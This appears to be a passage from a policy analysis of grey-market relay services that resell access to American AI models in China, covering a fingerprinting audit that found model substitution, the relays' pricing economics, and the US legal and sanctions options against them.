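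Chainalysis acknowledges that its data cannot confirm what caused these increases. Laboratories that want to distill a new model would pay more after its release, but so would thousands of programmers curious to try it. Blockchain records also omit the 60% of services that don't take cryptocurrency, and many customers of the other 40% presumably pay in yuan. The study is good evidence that buyers want the newest models, but it is only weak evidence of who they are or how much they spend.

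### Which model the buyer receives

The most careful measurement comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre. They looked for unofficial services in the code that scientists publish with their papers. Among 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called a commercial language model, and 21 of these (23%) used an unofficial service. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until it turned up no new ones.

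The researchers ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The 23% figure is more informative because its denominator is known. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They tried eight models on each service, six American and two from DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints, or combinations of service and model. They identified the models by fingerprinting, which distinguishes models by their different answers to the same odd question.

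1. The researchers send a fixed set of questions to many known models and convert each model's answers into a list of numbers, its fingerprint.
2. They send the same questions to the service and convert its answers in the same way.
3. They calculate the distance between the service's list and each fingerprint. The closest fingerprint is the likely model.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance. To check the method, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, only three of which served the advertised model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time, so if all 24 had been genuine, it should have flagged about one.

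The 46% mixes several kinds of mismatch, which the published matches allow one to separate.

| Closest match | American models (18 endpoints) | DeepSeek models (6 endpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| The named model | 11 | 2 |
| Another version, or a larger model from the same maker | 4 | 1 |
| A clearly weaker model | 3 | 3 |

In the middle row, a customer who paid for GPT-5-mini seems to have received the full GPT-5, which a cheat would not do on purpose. Two customers who asked for Gemini 2.0 Flash seem to have received the newer 2.5 version. Careless routing or matching errors may explain these cases. DeepSeek's models are Chinese, so substituting them has little to do with American restrictions. That leaves three of 18 American endpoints where the buyer apparently got a much worse model than the one advertised.

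Two of those three are doubtful. Services A and E sold a "GPT-5" whose closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China. The resold model's accuracy on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, which is too close for a model as small as GLM-4-9B. The match was also poor, with a distance of 21 for service A, compared with 13 between the official GPT-5 and its own fingerprint. A second statistical test confirmed that the answers differed from GPT-5's. Perhaps the services sent only some requests to the real model, or served a model that was missing from the reference collection.

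The substitute in the third case was more convincing. Service H's "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 43% on a set of hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 45%. On the mathematics competition, it scored only 3%, against 14% for GPT-4o-mini. A customer who tried a few science questions would probably not have noticed the difference.

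The largest gap in accuracy was on medical exam questions, where the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% and all three services scored about 37%, a gap of up to 47 percentage points. Yet the model passed the fingerprint check at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or cut the model's reasoning to save money, but they cannot prove it. It is odd that three separate services lost almost exactly the same amount, though a shared supplier would explain it. If each model and test counts equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for most of the average drop of 15 to 17 points on medical and legal questions.

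The audit covered only three services, in late 2025. It did not include Claude, the subject of most later reports on relays, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for the relays that Team Cymru counted.

### Whether bad goods limit evasion

In customs fraud, a false label deceives the officer, but the buyer gets the intended goods. The Houston defendants, for example, allegedly put an invented brand on Nvidia chips, and their customers knew what was inside the box. A relay that sells a cheap model under the name of an expensive one deceives the buyer instead. The reverse has also happened, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed off Claude's answers as their own models' answers.

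A Chinese programmer who pays for GPT-4o-mini and gets Qwen has bought a Chinese product with a misleading name and has not evaded the restriction. Counts of relays and advertised sales therefore overstate how much American model access reaches China, even if no buyers are deterred.

Economists call a market where sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't a "market for lemons", after bad used cars. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, the average quality falls, and the market may collapse. Zhang and colleagues see the same conditions in resold model access, where the seller knows which model answers and the customer sees only a name and a price. They found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, and argue that paying more therefore does not protect customers. However,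 their sample was only 24 endpoints at three services, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Other risks should put buyers off. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A relay's operator can read everything that passes through it, and some operators sell the transcripts. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays, citing fears of privacy breaches and illicit trade in data (Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). Dealers in China can sell restricted chips legally, but Zhang and colleagues note that relays fail to comply with Chinese rules on AI services, so both governments have a reason to dislike them.

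There is little sign that these problems have shrunk the market. Sellers have begun to display "verification passed" badges, and independent websites offer to test whether a relay serves the model it names. Badges that sellers award themselves are weak evidence, but outside tests help honest relays stand out, which is how a market for lemons recovers. Large buyers can avoid the problem by running their own pools, as MiniMax allegedly did. Unreliability probably deters customers who handle secrets or need exact results, such as hospitals and banks, more than hobbyists, who lose little from a bad answer. The laboratories that most worry American officials are also the best equipped to detect a fake.

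### Why resold access is cheap

Sellers usually advertise resold model access at much less than the official price, whereas smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column about reporting by The Information, describes a Beijing office building where six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models for as little as 10% of the official rate. *free tokens for sale*, by Okta, which sells sign-up security, examined an English-language service that charged 5–15% of the official rate.

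| Source | Offers covered | Price as a share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three examples from services A and H, late 2025 | 100–725% |
| Summary of the ChinaTalk report | Claude, cheapest offers | 10% |
| Lenhard | Ten cheapest of 49 relays, median for each | 2–6% |
| 안 | Resellers in Beijing, headline price | 10% |
| Okta | One English-language service | 5–15% |

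Uren's 70–90% discount comes from the ChinaTalk report, which Okta also cites, so these figures are not all independent. Lenhard's list covers only the cheapest relays. Lenhard also mistakenly describes a package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit for 425 yuan as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent. The price is actually 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the package costs about $60, a discount of 98%. The first row of the table shows that some services charged the official price or more, although Zhang and colleagues chose those examples to illustrate deception.

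Relays can undercut the official price because they often do not pay it, whereas a smuggler who buys goods at the factory price cannot sell below it for long. Relays use free credits that cloud companies give to new customers, share one flat-fee subscription among many people, or pay with stolen cards. Some also sell their customers' transcripts to laboratories, and some substitute a cheaper model.

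Suppose, using invented prices, that a relay pays a supplier $3 for an account with $100 of promotional credit and sells the credit at 10% of the official price. The relay earns $10 if its customers use all the credit, and covers its cost once they have used $30. A provider that closes the account after $50 of use cuts the relay's profit from $7 to $2. To make the relay unprofitable, the provider would have to close the account before $30 of use or stop offering credits that cost so little to obtain. The example shows why closing accounts has done so little to discourage relays.

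The difference in price largely reflects scarcity. A barred buyer in Shenzhen competes for a limited number of chips, each of which someone must first buy from a lawful seller. Model providers serve far more customers and sell to anyone who passes their checks, so a relay can add customers by adding accounts. If access restrictions made American models scarce in China, relays with working accounts could charge more than the official price. Most advertise a fraction of it, which suggests that fraud and promotions lower the cost of access by more than the restrictions raise it.

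Even at a discount, the restriction burdens buyers with lost privacy, interrupted service and doubt about which model they are using. The low price also depends on subsidies that the providers could withdraw. If they ended easy credits and shared subscriptions, the price in China would rise towards the official price plus the relay's costs. The amount above the official price would be the first real measure of how much the restriction hinders buyers.

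The discount also attracts people who are not barred from buying access directly. Okta found services that advertised in English and had fewer than 1,000 users each. A provider that dropped its ban on China would still have a problem with resold credits.

### What American law can reach

Feldman, Dagher and Xiao (2026) call the resale illegal in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, and argue that Washington already "has the tools to go after" the resellers. The resellers advertise openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram, so finding them is not the main difficulty.

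Against Chinese distillation, Just Security proposes using the Entity List, a new sanctions order under the emergency-powers law and related designations, in escalating stages. Another Lawfare essay adds criminal prosecution under the Export Control Reform Act.

Not all resale is clearly a crime. Stolen cards and false identities may support a fraud charge, but splitting a genuine subscription among ten people only breaks the provider's terms.

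An export prosecution would be harder still, since BIS has long held that remote use is not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog about the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identifies another obstacle, an exception in the export rules for software already widely disseminated. A reseller could argue that this exception also covers a model that anyone in most countries can sign up to use.

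Prosecutors also have to reach the defendants. Tremblay, in the William & Mary Law Review, finds that criminal charges for computer misuse and wire fraud have had limited success against hackers who work for the Chinese state. Resellers are somewhat easier targets because they seek profit and may want to travel or hold money abroad. But most of the services in the CISPA study had no verifiable owner to charge. Putting a relay on the Entity List would accomplish little for the same reason, and the fourth prediction suggests that a relay with a new name would soon replace it.

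The lists could hurt large companies that buy from relays, such as Alibaba, which has American investors. Uren expects action against relays to have limited effect and thinks targeting particular companies is more promising. But according to Reuters reporting that he cites, more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to join the Entity List in June 2026, and the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The second Lawfare essay objects that such tools do not address demand, while Chinese cities subsidise computing for AI developers.

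Sanctions on payments might work faster, as threatening foreign banks with sanctions did for a time in the Russian case. The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins, and would probably freeze those held by a sanctioned relay. But customers could still pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and sanctioning either company would be a far more serious step than acting against a few resellers.

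American companies also supply relays with hosting, credits and protection against attacks. Okta reported the services it found to Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, and to Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Cloudflare put a phishing warning on one relay's site, but by 16 July it had declined to act on another address the relay used. The fifth prediction implies that liability would affect companies like these more than it would anonymous sellers. Liability would probably also lead them to turn away some honest small customers, who can look much like relays when they first sign up.
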